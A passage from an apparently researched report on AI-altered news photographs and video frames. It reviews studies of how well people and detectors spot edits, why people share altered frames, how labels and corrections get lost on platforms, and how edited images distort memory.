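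Each photograph had five versions, and each person saw only one version of it. One was untouched. In the others, an AI tool had replaced an object with something plausible or implausible, over a small area (5–10% of the picture) or a large one (25–40%). In a photograph of a dog and a bed, for example, the small edits replaced the dog with a cat or a toaster, and the large edits replaced the bed with a leather ottoman or a surfboard. Deng also had a language model check the pictures for visible flaws and remade those that failed, so that an implausible object would stand out because it was out of place rather than because it was badly drawn.

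People spent about 60% of their looking time on the edited area when it was large and 16% when it was small. The plausibility of the new object made no measurable difference to where they looked, but the odds of a correct verdict were about 2.2 times as high for an implausible edit as for a plausible one. Deng concludes that size determines whether people look at an edit, but recognising it as fake depends on plausibility.

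Even a wandering gaze lands more often on a larger area, so the finding about size is less informative than it sounds. Relative to their area, small edits attracted more attention than large ones. Size also slightly affected verdicts, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 1.3, but this effect was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The trial counts imply that people judged about half of the edited pictures correctly (841 of 1,704). Their gaze reached the edit in 1,381 trials and missed it in 323. Even if all 323 of those trials ended in a wrong answer, people had looked at the edit and still accepted the picture in at least 540 of the 863 errors (63%). The main problem was therefore failing to notice the edit despite looking at it, as the radiologists had done with the gorilla.

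Webcam eye tracking is imprecise, and Deng describes the sample as pilot-scale. The analysis also leaves out the untouched photographs, so the 49% success rate can't be separated from a general tendency to answer "real". That tendency is a less likely explanation for the effect of plausibility, because it would affect toasters and cats equally.

Misleading news pictures are harder to spot when the edit is plausible, and a pistol at the scene of a shooting looks far more natural than a toaster on a bed. The details that matter can also be much smaller than anything Deng tested. In a 1,280 by 720 pixel frame, 5% of the area is a square about 215 pixels on each side, while an object in someone's hand might cover 60 by 100 pixels, less than 1% of the frame. Viewers will probably look at the hand anyway if everyone is arguing about it, but in Deng's results, people who looked at a plausible edit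 often still failed to detect it.

The Pretti frame doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because many people shared it even though a missing head is an extremely implausible edit. But Deng's participants knew they were looking for AI edits, whereas people sharing the frame mostly thought they were looking at a photograph of a killing.

### Old film, landscapes and better tools

The kind of scene also affects whether viewers can tell. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people who had no professional experience with AI or video production. Half of the clips were genuine, six were real footage extended by outpainting, and twelve were fully generated from text or animated from a still image. Participants did not know how many clips were fake and could replay each one as often as they liked.

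Viewers caught 49% of the outpainted clips and recognised 64% of the genuine ones. This gives a *d′* of 0.33, much lower than the values for inpainting in the other studies. They caught only 32% of the outpainted historical clips. If the genuine clips were evenly divided among the study's three themes of film, history and nature, viewers also called about 28% of the genuine film and historical clips AI-generated, so they could barely tell outpainted historical footage from genuine footage.

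Old film is often soft and grainy, which probably makes the invented margins easier to hide. If so, the result is also relevant to modern news footage, because the recordings people most want to extend or sharpen are usually poor. This is only a hint, however, because the 32% comes from just two clips, which may have been unusually convincing.

Viewers caught more of the outpainting in nature scenes (61%), mostly because they were more suspicious of nature clips in general. They also called about 52% of the genuine nature clips AI-generated. The *d′* for these clips is about 0.23, lower than for outpainting overall.

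In a study by Sarfraz and colleagues, participants answered "AI-generated" for about 57% of the AI clips and 36% of the genuine ones, which was slightly less than half of all their answers. These averages don't support the paper's conclusion that people have a general bias towards assuming that videos are synthetic, although participants were suspicious of genuine landscapes.

Viewers caught 80% of the outpainted clips in the *FakeParts* study but only 49% in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, probably because of differences in the clips. The *FakeParts* clips were two seconds long, measured 576 by 320 pixels and ran at eight frames a second. Sarfraz and colleagues used a different tool to make high-definition clips of 8 to 12 seconds, and had designers produce several candidates for each and keep the best. Someone who wants to deceive people can do the same. The gap between the two studies'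 detection rates for outpainting was larger than the gap between most kinds of edit in *FakeParts*, so such a rate means little without knowing which tool made the clips and how much effort went into them.

### Comparison with face deepfakes

Researchers have studied faces for longer than altered scenes. *Is this real?* (2026) summarises earlier work in which people recognised generated faces in still images no better than chance in some studies and with 60–65% accuracy in others. Accuracy for deepfake videos ranged from 58% to 89%. These figures are for swapped, animated or wholly invented faces, not altered objects, but the results for inpainting fall near the bottom of the video range.

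Much of the variation in detection rates comes from the quality of the fake. *Can deepfakes be used to study emotion perception?* cites an experiment in which people caught 71% of the lower-quality deepfakes but only 24% of the high-quality ones. In the studies it reviews, viewers recognised genuine videos as genuine 60% to 75% of the time, which is close to the rates in the newer work on altered pictures. It therefore seems normal for people who know they are being tested to mistake roughly 25% to 40% of genuine material for fake.

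Familiarity with faces seems to have helped viewers little in the *FakeParts* study, where participants caught face swaps only 2.4 points more often than inpainted clips, well within the margin of error. There was some reason to expect a bigger difference. The same review reports that viewers recognise face deepfakes by taking in the face as a whole, and that they do worse when the face is upside down. Nobody is that practised at looking at a stretch of pavement or a dark object in a hand.

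People also tend to overrate their ability to spot fakes, as several of the face studies summarised in *Is this real?* found. A viewer's certainty is therefore not a good reason to trust their judgement.

### Automated detectors and small edits

Software often does no better than people at detecting small edits, even though it can measure patterns in the pixels that nobody can see. *Detecting Localized Deepfakes* (Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) tested three detectors trained on fully generated images on about 337,000 inpainted pictures and 31,000 genuine ones. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen altered picture as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

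All three detectors performed close to chance when the edit covered less than 5% of the picture, and substantially better when it covered more than 20%. The best detector matched its performance on fully generated images only when the edit covered about 65% of the picture. An edit the size of an object in someone's hand falls in the range where these detectors are least useful.

The same detector scored between 0.88 and 0.90 on four inpainting tools but only 0.41 to 0.45 on the newer Firefly and Flux models. The Firefly and Flux edits were also much smaller, covering 5.5% of the image on average, against 56.4% for the other four. Some of the drop must come from the smaller edits, but the overall scores don't show how much, so they don't prove that better tools defeat detection.

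Editing tools that work from typed requests pose a different problem, because they redraw the whole picture. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Edit*, tested existing detectors on photographs that Google's Nano-Banana model had changed in one place or region. None scored above 0.58. When the researchers trained several detectors on edits from that model, the scores rose to between 0.93 and 1. But these detectors had mainly learned to recognise one tool's output, so their scores fell to between 0.41 and 0.70 on another tool's versions of the same photographs.

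When the tool is known, a detector trained on its edits can be very useful. One such detector caught 60% of Nano-Banana's edits while wrongly flagging only 4% of genuine photographs. People in the *FakeParts* study caught a similar share of inpainted clips but wrongly rejected genuine ones six times as often. But a reader who finds a suspicious picture online seldom knows which tool made it, and a detector trained on a different tool may do no better than chance.

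Video detectors have had similar trouble. Brison and colleagues ran seven detectors on their clips and averaged the probability each gave that a clip was fake. The highest average for inpainted clips was 34%. Two detectors rated inpainted clips as less likely to be fake than genuine ones (7% against 16%, and 9% against 19%). Overall, people were right about 75% of the time and the best detector 65% of the time. The detectors were built before 2026, and most process frames separately.

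In most of the known cases, fact-checkers exposed an altered frame by finding the source footage, and AI models can now attempt this too. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 222 misleading videos and asked them to identify the three to five false points in each. The models could search the web for related footage.

GPT-5.5 did best, finding 61% of the false points overall. It found 99% of them in videos where editors had spliced in other footage to exaggerate or play down an event, but only 13.9% in videos where a generative tool had added, removed or replaced an object. The test was deliberately hard, because Yu and colleagues kept only videos whose manipulation GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could not identify visually, and newer models may do better. Finding the original of a spliced clip usually reveals the splice, but a single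 altered object is easy to overlook even with the original at hand. People overlooked such changes too in the flickering photographs of 1997.

### Why ordinary viewers may do worse

Every study of altered pictures described here asked participants whether each item was real or fake, which strongly hinted that some were fake. People don't normally look at news photographs with that question in mind, so their detection rate in ordinary life is probably lower than 60%, and their false alarm rate is probably lower than in the studies too. These four studies don't show how much lower either rate would be.

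Fakes were also far more common in the tests than they are likely to be in a news feed, though this may affect accuracy less than expected. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 2,215 people, in which the share of fakes had no statistically significant effect on how well participants told fabricated political speeches from real ones. However, the experiments tested invented speeches rather than altered scenes, and participants still had to judge whether each item was authentic.

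Many of the tools used in these studies are out of date. Nebioglu and colleagues used image models including Stable Diffusion 1.4, which came out in 2022. *FakeParts* used two programs to remove objects, one of which was ProPainter, from 2023. Nobody chose ProPainter in Netflix's later comparison of removal tools. Current tools leave fewer visible faults, so detection rates would probably be lower if these studies were repeated with the tools of late 2026.

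The pictures in these studies also differ from those that spread as misinformation. The researchers mostly used everyday photographs, street and indoor scenes, stock footage and clips from public video collections. The closest to news was the archive footage in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues. Replacing a dog with a cat doesn't change an important story, and participants had no caption, source or earlier reports to help them judge the pictures. The results could therefore overstate or understate how well viewers detect altered frames. A caption can make a weapon added to a frame more believable, but replies under a post or a second video of the same event can expose the edit.

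Also, none of the four studies tested AI enhancement, which was behind most of the cases from Minneapolis, Kuwait and Washington. For an enhanced frame, it may be more useful to ask which details the camera recorded than whether the frame was altered. Many viewers can see that someone has sharpened the picture, but a viewer who correctly calls it AI-enhanced can still believe that the pistol was there.

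However, some altered frames posted online are easier to spot than those in the experiments, at least for anyone who examines them. Deng used software to remove pictures with obvious flaws, and Sarfraz and colleagues kept only their best clips. People who post altered frames often take no such care, as the headless agent shows.

### A study that would settle the question

A better test would use real but little-known events that several people had filmed, so that the researchers knew what had happened. For each event, they would prepare a genuine blurry frame, a plain enlargement, an AI-enhanced version with only harmless errors, and a version in which a current tool had changed one detail that mattered to the story. The test would need dozens of events, because results from two clips may depend more on the clips than on viewers' ability to spot alterations.

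Participants would scroll through an imitation news feed of about 40 posts, two of them with altered frames. One group would hear nothing about AI, another would read a general notice that some pictures online are altered, and a third would have to search for fakes. Afterwards, everyone would answer questions about the events, such as what a man was holding, and say how sure they were. The researchers would ask last whether any picture had seemed altered and, if so, where. With 1,000 people, each group would have about 2,000 chances to catch an altered frame, enough to measure its detection rate to within two or three percentage points.

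The comparison between the groups would matter most. If people who had heard nothing about AI noticed altered frames nearly as often as those searching for them, the existing laboratory figures would be a fair guide to how often viewers notice them in ordinary life. If they noticed hardly any, and described the invented detail as confidently as other people described a real one, a detection rate of 60% would be close to the best viewers can manage, and the rate in ordinary life would be far lower.

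## Why people trust and share altered frames

People scrolling through a feed mostly judge what a picture shows, not how it was made. They are more likely to believe a caption when the picture looks real and seems to prove it, and AI enhancement can make a blurry frame look more real and more like proof. Their reasons for sharing the picture are less clear. Many seem to be deceived, but that doesn't explain all the sharing. Most of the research used fully generated pictures or plain text, so applying the findings to altered frames requires some inference.

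### What makes a frame look trustworthy

People watching a video normally follow the event and pay little attention to the rest of the picture. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?*, tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched five-second clips. Half of the clips were real, and Google's Veo 3.1 generated each of the others from a single real frame and a description. In the first part, participants only described each clip in a sentence. In the second, they said whether AI had made it.

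One generated clip showed a burning stick popping a balloon while a stick on a nearby apparatus turned into two. While describing the clip, people looked mainly at the burst and then at the remains on the table. While checking for AI, they spread their attention more widely and looked more at the faulty apparatus. This is only one example, but across the generated clips, people checking for AI also looked at each spot more briefly and moved their eyes farther between spots. Everyone described the clips first, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the difference. If people looked at the frame of Alex Pretti's killing the way they looked at clips they were describing, they looked mainly at the man and the gun, and the headless agent was part of the background.

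People tend to accept pictures as real, but less so once someone questions them. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 973 US adults judge silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them fully AI-generated, and found no significant bias towards calling the clips real or generated. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) showed 162 people an unaltered recording of a lecture about viruses. When asked whether it had been digitally altered, only half said no.

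Clarity is a second cue. Wegmann and colleagues showed another 171 people the same lecture with a faint, shifting duplicate laid over the picture, which made it hard to watch but left the words unchanged. Viewers rated the clear version 6.2 out of 7 for credibility and the degraded one 5.8. Suspicion may explain the drop better than the common view that information feels truer when it is easier to take in. About three-quarters of the people who saw the degraded version thought someone had altered it, and people who suspected alteration gave lower ratings in all three of the group's experiments. In the second experiment, a milder overlay did not significantly lower credibility compared with the untouched video.

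This is weak support for the idea that sharpening a frame makes people trust it more. The researchers degraded a clear video rather than enhancing a poor one, and viewers may expect security footage to be blurry. Sharpness did help the Pretti frame stand out. Roley reported that it spread rapidly on four platforms, where its apparent quality contrasted with the grainy footage already shared. That contrast may have drawn attention to the frame without making people more likely to believe it.

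The best evidence on how pictures affect belief in a caption comes from Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025), in *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*. They paired 20 pictures from the image generator Midjourney with false headlines written to fit them, and 20 real photographs with true headlines. The pictures showed animals, accidents, natural disasters and strange phenomena. A group of 212 people rated each picture from 0 to 10 on how realistic it was, how surprising it was and how much evidence it gave for its headline. They then went through the pairs again and rated how much they believed each headline.

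Belief in a false headline rose by 0.36 points for each extra point participants gave its picture for realism, and by 0.29 for each extra point they gave it for evidence. How surprising the picture was made no difference. Average belief was 4.1 for false headlines and 4.8 for true ones, so participants were unsure about most of them and barely told the two kinds apart.

These are correlations, because nobody varied how realistic the same picture looked. Part of the link may come from people who give high ratings to everything. A further test did vary the task, with another 150 participants rating the headlines without first assessing the pictures. Their belief in the false headlines averaged 4.4, compared with 4.1 among those who had assessed the pictures, while belief in the true headlines was practically the same. Looking critically at a picture therefore seems to make people slightly less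 likely to believe false headlines without making them doubt true ones.

Guo and colleagues also told participants which headlines were false. Average belief in those headlines then fell to 2.1, and it was no higher for headlines that had been shown with more realistic pictures. However, participants did not see the pictures while reading the corrections or giving their new ratings. Outside the study, people often still see the picture when a false claim is corrected.

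An altered frame should do well on both qualities that mattered in this study. It looks realistic because most of it is real, and the part that AI adds is often the thing the caption claims, such as a weapon or a muzzle flash. Unlike Midjourney pictures, it also comes from an event that happened. A reader who checks whether there was a shooting in Minneapolis that day will find that there was, and may not check further.

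None of the experiments described here varied whether other reports confirmed the event. The closest test on altered pictures is Deng's eye-tracking study, in which people were much more likely to accept an edit when the new object suited the scene. People can also doubt a genuine picture because it seems implausible. In *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), many participants at first thought a real photograph of Donald Trump at McDonald's was fabricated. Guo's result on surprise seems to conflict with this, but a picture of a strange animal can surprise viewers without contradicting anything they know.

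People also tend to believe what suits them. The Minnesota Star Tribune quotes Peter Adams of the News Literacy Project, an education charity, as saying that bias can lead people to "under-scrutinize things we want to believe". The charity's example was a fake video that added invented stickers to Renee Good's car, including one that read "Antifa Super Soldier". It suggested that viewers who already thought of Good as a deranged leftist would more readily accept the stickers. This is expert opinion, although the "myside bias" in Gawronski's review is consistent with it. Guo and colleagues avoided political headlines to keep prior attitudes out of their results, so their figures may understate how much a realistic picture can help a claim that people want to be true.

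A trusted or official poster is the least studied of these cues. Wegmann and colleagues used an unknown presenter so that reputation could not influence the ratings. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, tested a social media feed that showed how openly each account had disclosed its use of AI. Fifteen viewers used that record to judge AI-made and AI-edited pictures of the US-Iran conflict, but approving of an account's disclosures did not consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. The test was small and concerned openness rather than rank, so it offers little evidence of how people respond when a senator, a retired general or the White House posts an altered picture.

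### Three explanations for sharing

People who share an altered frame may believe it is real. They may be able to tell that something is wrong but not stop to consider whether the picture is accurate. Or they may care little about the details because the picture expresses something they believe is true. These explanations lead to different predictions about what would change a sharer's mind.

| Why people share | If someone tells them which detail AI invented | If someone asks them to think about accuracy | If they can share the genuine frame instead |
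|---|---|---|---|
| They are deceived | Much less sharing | Little change, unless they can spot the edit | Most switch |
| They don't stop to think | Much less sharing | Less sharing of edits they can recognise | Most switch |
| The picture expresses a truth | Little change | Little change | They switch only if it makes the point as well |

A warning that reduces sharing therefore counts against the third explanation, but researchers can't use it to tell the first two apart. To do that, they need to ask people to think about accuracy without giving them new information.

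### Are sharers deceived?

People are generally more willing to share fakes they take for real. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), participants were less likely to say they would share images they judged to be deepfakes than images they judged to be real. Training to spot deepfakes also made participants less willing to share them, without significantly reducing their willingness to share real images, but this effect was gone two weeks later. *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* describes the same pattern in Chinese readers of written claims, whose willingness to share rose only for the false claims they misjudged as true.

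Xue and colleagues showed each participant 18 clips and asked whether AI had made each one, how sure they were from 0% to 100%, and how likely they would be to send it to family or friends. Participants' average accuracy was 62.5%. The researchers measured overconfidence by subtracting each person's accuracy from their average certainty. People one standard deviation higher in overconfidence scored 0.33 points higher on the seven-point sharing scale.

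Overconfidence went with more willingness to share a clip when people took it for a real recording and less willingness when they took it for AI, as the first explanation predicts. But the effect within individual clips was tiny (0.05 points), and the average willingness to share was only 2.4 out of 7. Participants also had to decide whether AI had made each clip just before saying whether they would share it, which probably made that judgment affect sharing more than it would in a real feed. The study was also unlikely to find much support for the third explanation, because a fake clip of a cat or a cook gives people little to express.

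A stronger test is to change what people believe and see whether their sharing changes too. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues did this in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), using two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one post with a misleading AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already exposed. The post appeared either alone or with one of several labels. Participants said whether they would share it and, after an unrelated task, how much they believed its claim.

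In the first experiment, labeling the picture as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, a small but statistically significant amount. It lowered willingness to share by 0.04, which could easily be chance. In the second experiment, the same kind of label again reduced belief, but the 0.07 drop in willingness to share was not statistically significant. These results suggest that being deceived is not the only reason people share such pictures.

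The result is weaker evidence against the first explanation than it appears, because the labels changed belief only slightly. In the first experiment, the margin of error for the change in sharing runs from a fall of 0.15 to a rise of 0.08, which just includes a fall as large as the one in belief. Roughly pooling the two experiments makes an equal fall unlikely, but one about half that size is still possible. Other labels in the first experiment, which called the picture altered, manipulated or checked by fact-checkers, did reduce sharing. But they also imply that the picture is disreputable, so some people may have held back out of embarrassment rather than disbelief.

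### Do they stop to think?

The psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand have argued that people often share misinformation because, although they care about accuracy, they aren't thinking about it when they decide what to share. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* describes a test of this idea in which researchers ask participants to rate the accuracy of a single politically neutral headline, then show them other stories and ask which they would share. The rating question gives no information about those stories, so it should make participants more selective if they had been distracted, but not if they had been sharing falsehoods knowingly.

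Accuracy prompts made people slightly more selective about what they shared. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 of their group's experiments, with 26,863 participants. The prompts reduced people's intentions to share false headlines by 10% relative to a control group. For example, if 40 people in 100 would have shared a false headline without a prompt, about 36 would share it after one.

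An independent replication, *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* (Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden, 2021), found an even smaller effect. It repeated one of the experiments on COVID-19 headlines and found no effect among the first 701 people. After a planned second round brought the total to 1,583, there was a small but statistically significant effect. Inattention is probably a real cause of sharing, but the prompts remove only a small part of the problem. A single question at the start of a survey may also be too weak to remove all the inattention.

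Prompts may help even less with altered frames. A false headline often sounds doubtful once someone thinks about it, but someone who thinks about an enhanced frame may reasonably conclude that the event was real and the picture looks like it. Even people who know they are looking for fakes miss about four in ten inpainted pictures. Belief fell slightly among participants in Guo's study who assessed each picture first. This suggests that a prompt should direct attention to the picture as well as the claim, but the study didn't measure sharing.

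### Does the picture say something true for them?

Some people keep defending a picture after they learn that AI altered it. Kay Burley did so with the Minneapolis picture, and the White House defended its altered photograph of an arrest as a meme. Such people seem to treat the picture more like a cartoon or a slogan, and people on either side could use the Pretti frame this way.

Data from X also show that a picture can spread widely without being convincing. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) used a language model to rate how believable a large set of misleading posts were. It put 77% of the posts with AI-made content in the lowest category, compared with 62% of the rest, yet the AI posts spread further. The model was told that every post was misleading, which may have lowered its ratings. Many of the posts were entertainment,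 which people can enjoy without believing.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025) examines images shared on X during the three months before the 2024 US election. About 12% of them appeared to be AI-generated, and around 10% of users accounted for 80% of the sharing of AI-generated images. The heaviest sharers were more likely to lean right, pay for X Premium and behave like automated accounts. Such users probably share political pictures to support a side, as Simon, Altay and Mercier would expect, though heavy partisans can be deceived too. The finding also concerns AI-generated images in general rather than altered video frames specifically.

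Of the three explanations, deception seems to fit altered frames best in the hours after an event. The pictures look plausible, the event is real, and Senator Durbin's staff said they regretted their mistake once others had pointed it out. Expression probably matters more later, among people who have heard that the picture is altered and post it anyway. This judgement is based on cases and related research. None of these experiments let people choose between an altered frame and the genuine one, the choice shown in the last column of the table. That choice would be especially informative because someone who wants to show what happened should be glad to have the real frame, while someone who prefers the altered version after learning what AI added has another reason for sharing it.

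### How far AI-made posts travel on X

Platform records show people's actual behavior rather than their stated intentions. The most useful records come from Community Notes, X's system of user-written corrections. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree with each other agree that it is helpful.

Drolsbach and colleagues collected 82,076 posts that had received such a note between January 2023 and January 2025. Note writers reported AI-made content in 6,024 of them (7.3%). These posts received on average 40% more views, 17% more reposts and 48% more likes than the other misleading posts. After the researchers allowed for topic, tone, type of media, account size and similar differences, the gaps narrowed to 12%, 16% and 19%.

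The accounts behind the AI posts were smaller, averaging about 596,000 followers against 882,000 for the others, though a few very large accounts inflate both averages. They were also newer, at 6.9 years old against 8.3. A misleading AI picture therefore doesn't need a famous account to spread. Verified accounts got more views for their misleading posts but fewer reposts and likes, after the researchers adjusted for follower numbers and other differences. Verification seems to bring a picture more views without making people more likely to share it.

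These figures don't separate altered frames from invented scenes. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) comes closer by sorting more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts, dating from 2021 to January 2026, into genuine pictures with misleading captions, edited pictures and AI-generated ones. The "reach" column in the table compares a category's share of each month's most popular 1% of posts with its share of all posts, so 1 means the category was as likely as average to go viral.

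| Kind of post | Share of sample | Reach | Median hours to first proposed note | Posts on which raters agreed about a note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, misleading caption | 60.2% | 0.91 | 9.4 | 28.4% |
| Image, edited | 23.3% | 1.02 | 8.5 | 30.4% |
| Image, AI-generated | 16.3% | 1.56 | 11.7 | 30.5% |
| Video, misleading caption | 75.6% | 0.97 | 9.1 | 29.5% |
| Video, edited | 9.3% | 1.13 | 9.8 | 29.9% |
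| Video, AI-generated | 12.8% | 1.25 | 11.3 | 36.2% |

AI-generated posts accounted for most of the extra reach, while edited ones did little better than average. An altered frame could fall into either group, depending on whether the note's writer called it "digitally altered" or "AI-generated", so the table doesn't show how far such frames usually spread, and the figures for AI posts may not apply to them. The AI-generated posts also drew relatively more likes and fewer replies and reposts than genuine pictures with misleading captions, which suggests that many people just enjoyed them.

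Most of the misleading pictures in these records were genuine ones with the wrong caption, which again gives some support to Simon and colleagues' view that forgers don't need AI. But the records cover only flagged posts, so, like fact-checks, they miss altered frames that nobody questions.

### Corrections that arrive late

Raters often take hours to agree on a note. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 15.3 hours between a post's publication and its first helpful note. The average was 65.7 hours because some notes took many days. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, also found a median lag of more than 15 hours and points out that most people see a post within the first few hours. It also sampled widely shared false claims about two American hurricanes in 2024. Only 10% ever received a visible note, and those notes took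 46 hours on average to appear.

*Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites earlier findings that notes typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement had already happened, and that 91% of posts with a proposed note never had one shown. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared, though this was less common on posts with pictures or video.

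These delays may have shortened since July 2025, when X began letting outside developers run AI programs that write notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that these programs speed up the process, while people still decide which notes to display. Even a fast note would probably lag behind an enhanced frame, which can be ready within an hour of the event.

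### How an "enhanced" label gets lost

Some altered pictures are never labeled. A magazine creator told LeeYouk about using AI to extend pictures to fit a page layout without disclosing it. The creator considered the edits minor and feared that an AI label would make readers assume AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Someone who sharpens a news picture could easily reason the same way.

When someone does warn that a frame was altered, the warning is usually in the caption or a reply. Neither is saved with the picture, and the next person to post it writes a new caption, as happened with the enhanced clip from the White House Correspondents' Association dinner. Something similar can happen to openly synthetic material. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes a fully generated clip of a huge explosion that people reshared on several platforms as real footage from Iran.

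Signals embedded in a file to identify it as AI-made often fail at the first upload. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made pictures and videos with ten popular AI tools and posted them on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The files carried standard signals of this kind, but the platforms labelled only 61% of the uploads and commonly stripped the signals afterwards. If someone downloads a stripped copy and posts it elsewhere, the second platform has no signal to detect, even if the first labelled the file correctly.

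A screenshot has the same effect in one step, because it creates a new file without the old one's data. A watermark can survive this, as Google's evidently did in the sharpened picture of the American pilot in Kuwait, but readers have to think to check for it. *Reality Perception Gap* (2026) shows that when platforms compress a video again, they remove much of the fine detail that some detectors use to find other traces of AI.

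The platform then shows the copy to people who don't know the account it came from. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (2024) found that Facebook's feed sometimes recommended unlabelled AI images to users who did not follow the page. Those users don't know whether the page usually posts news, jokes or AI art. When a picture appears on television or a printed poster, as in the Senate, viewers have no account to look up, and whoever chose the picture has implicitly vouched for it.

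Corrections have the same weakness because they are attached to a post rather than to the picture in it. During the Israel-Hamas war, ProPublica and the Tow Center, a journalism institute, found debunked images and videos that had a Community Note on one post but not on others. X had announced better software for matching copies.

A screenshot can even turn an unapproved correction into misinformation. Columbia Journalism Review describes an incorrect draft note on X that led people to accuse the news channel MSNBC of manipulation over footage of a protest. X's system never approved the note, but screenshots of it spread without any sign that it was a draft. Senator Ted Cruz based a post on the screenshots and later deleted it.

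## Do altered frames change what people believe and remember?

Altered pictures can change what people remember of a scene they saw minutes earlier. A fake video can keep affecting their opinion of someone even after a warning that it is fake, though such warnings remove a good part of the effect. It is much less clear how long these effects last. None of the experiments described here used an AI-enhanced news frame, so we can only infer that their results apply to such frames.

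### Misremembering the original picture

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of the effect on memory. In the study, 200 Americans had two minutes to look through 24 photographs of daily life, news and documentary subjects. They then played Pac-Man for two minutes before looking at a second set of pictures.

A control group saw the same photographs again. Another group saw versions edited with Photoshop's AI tools. The other two groups watched five-second videos that an AI model had generated from either the original photographs or the edited ones. Only 12 of the 24 photographs had an edited version. The edits included changing a woman's expression, removing melting ice and adding a military vehicle.

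Finally, everyone answered a question about each original photograph, such as whether the bride had been smiling, while looking at a copy with the relevant part covered. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory. The table shows the share of wrong answers, grouped by what the edit had changed.

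| What the edit changed | Originals again (control) | Videos of originals | Edited stills | Videos of edited stills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 19.0% | 24.0% | 41.8% | 45.3% |
| Objects | 15.6% | 18.7% | 20.9% | 36.7% |
| Surroundings | 9.5% | 16.0% | 24.8% | 33.3% |
| All 12 pictures | 18.9% | 23.7% | 31.4% | 38.7% |

People who watched videos of edited pictures had about 4.6 false memories out of 12, 2.05 times as many as the control group's 2.3. They were also 1.19 times as confident in those false memories (5.4 against 4.5). Pataranutaporn and colleagues combined the two measures by adding a person's confidence for each correct answer and subtracting it for each wrong one. The average score was 32 in the control group and 3 among people who had seen videos of edited pictures, because their confident mistakes almost cancelled out their correct answers.

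Editing the photographs caused more false memories than animating them did. Videos of unedited photographs did not produce significantly more false memories than the photographs themselves, and the researchers reported no significant difference between edited stills and videos made from them. Animating the edited stills did reduce correct answers, from 54% to 44%.

The row for objects matters most for news pictures, because disputes are often about what someone was holding. Edited stills raised errors about objects by only five percentage points, which could easily be chance. The percentages imply that each type of edit covered three pictures and that the breakdown leaves out the other three. The paper reports an increase of 2.2 times for surroundings, but its own figures give 3.5.

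Counting every wrong answer as a false memory also overstates the effect. The control group saw no altered pictures and still got nearly a fifth of the questions wrong, so about half the errors in the worst-affected group would probably have happened anyway. Some participants may have remembered nothing about a photograph and relied on the version they had seen most recently. The altered picture still caused that mistake, but it isn't quite the same as remembering something that never happened.

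All four groups saw the second set with a label calling the pictures enhanced, and the introduction had told them to expect "filtered" versions. The label did not prevent the errors, but the experiment can't show whether it reduced them, because nobody saw the pictures without it. Younger people had slightly more false memories, while distrust of the media and familiarity with AI filters made no significant difference.

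The experiment is a fairly good model of someone who watches a bystander's video of a shooting and sees a sharpened still from it later that day. It doesn't model the many people who see only the still. They have no accurate memory for it to overwrite, so the first version of the event they learn is wrong.

### Doctored video before generative AI

Psychologists had been running experiments with doctored video for well over a decade before Pataranutaporn and colleagues published what they believed was the first study of how manipulated videos affect false memories. *Digitally manipulating memory*, by Nash, Wade and Lindsay, tested whether doctored clips could make people believe and remember that they had performed simple actions. In *Why do doctored images distort memory?*, Nash, Wade and Brewer (2009) filmed people copying a research assistant's actions. Two days later, they showed the participants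 clips of actions they had neither seen nor performed, then tested their memory. Pataranutaporn and colleagues' own paper also mentions earlier research on deepfakes and false political memories. Their narrower claim, that theirs is among the first studies of AI editing and false memory, is more plausible.

An older experiment came very close to using an altered frame, though a person made the edit without AI. Nash and Wade (2008), in *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, filmed British students answering quiz questions on a computer and gambling fake money on their answers. They were to take money from the bank when they saw a green tick and return some when they saw a red cross. Between sessions, the researchers took a 10-to-20-second clip in which the student had answered correctly and replaced the tick with a cross. The rest of the clip was genuine, but the student now appeared to be stealing.

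An experimenter then accused each student of taking the money and asked for a signed confession, which would cost the student a £6 payment. Half of the students watched the doctored clip, and the others only heard that a video existed. Across two experiments with 30 students each, 58 of the 60 signed.

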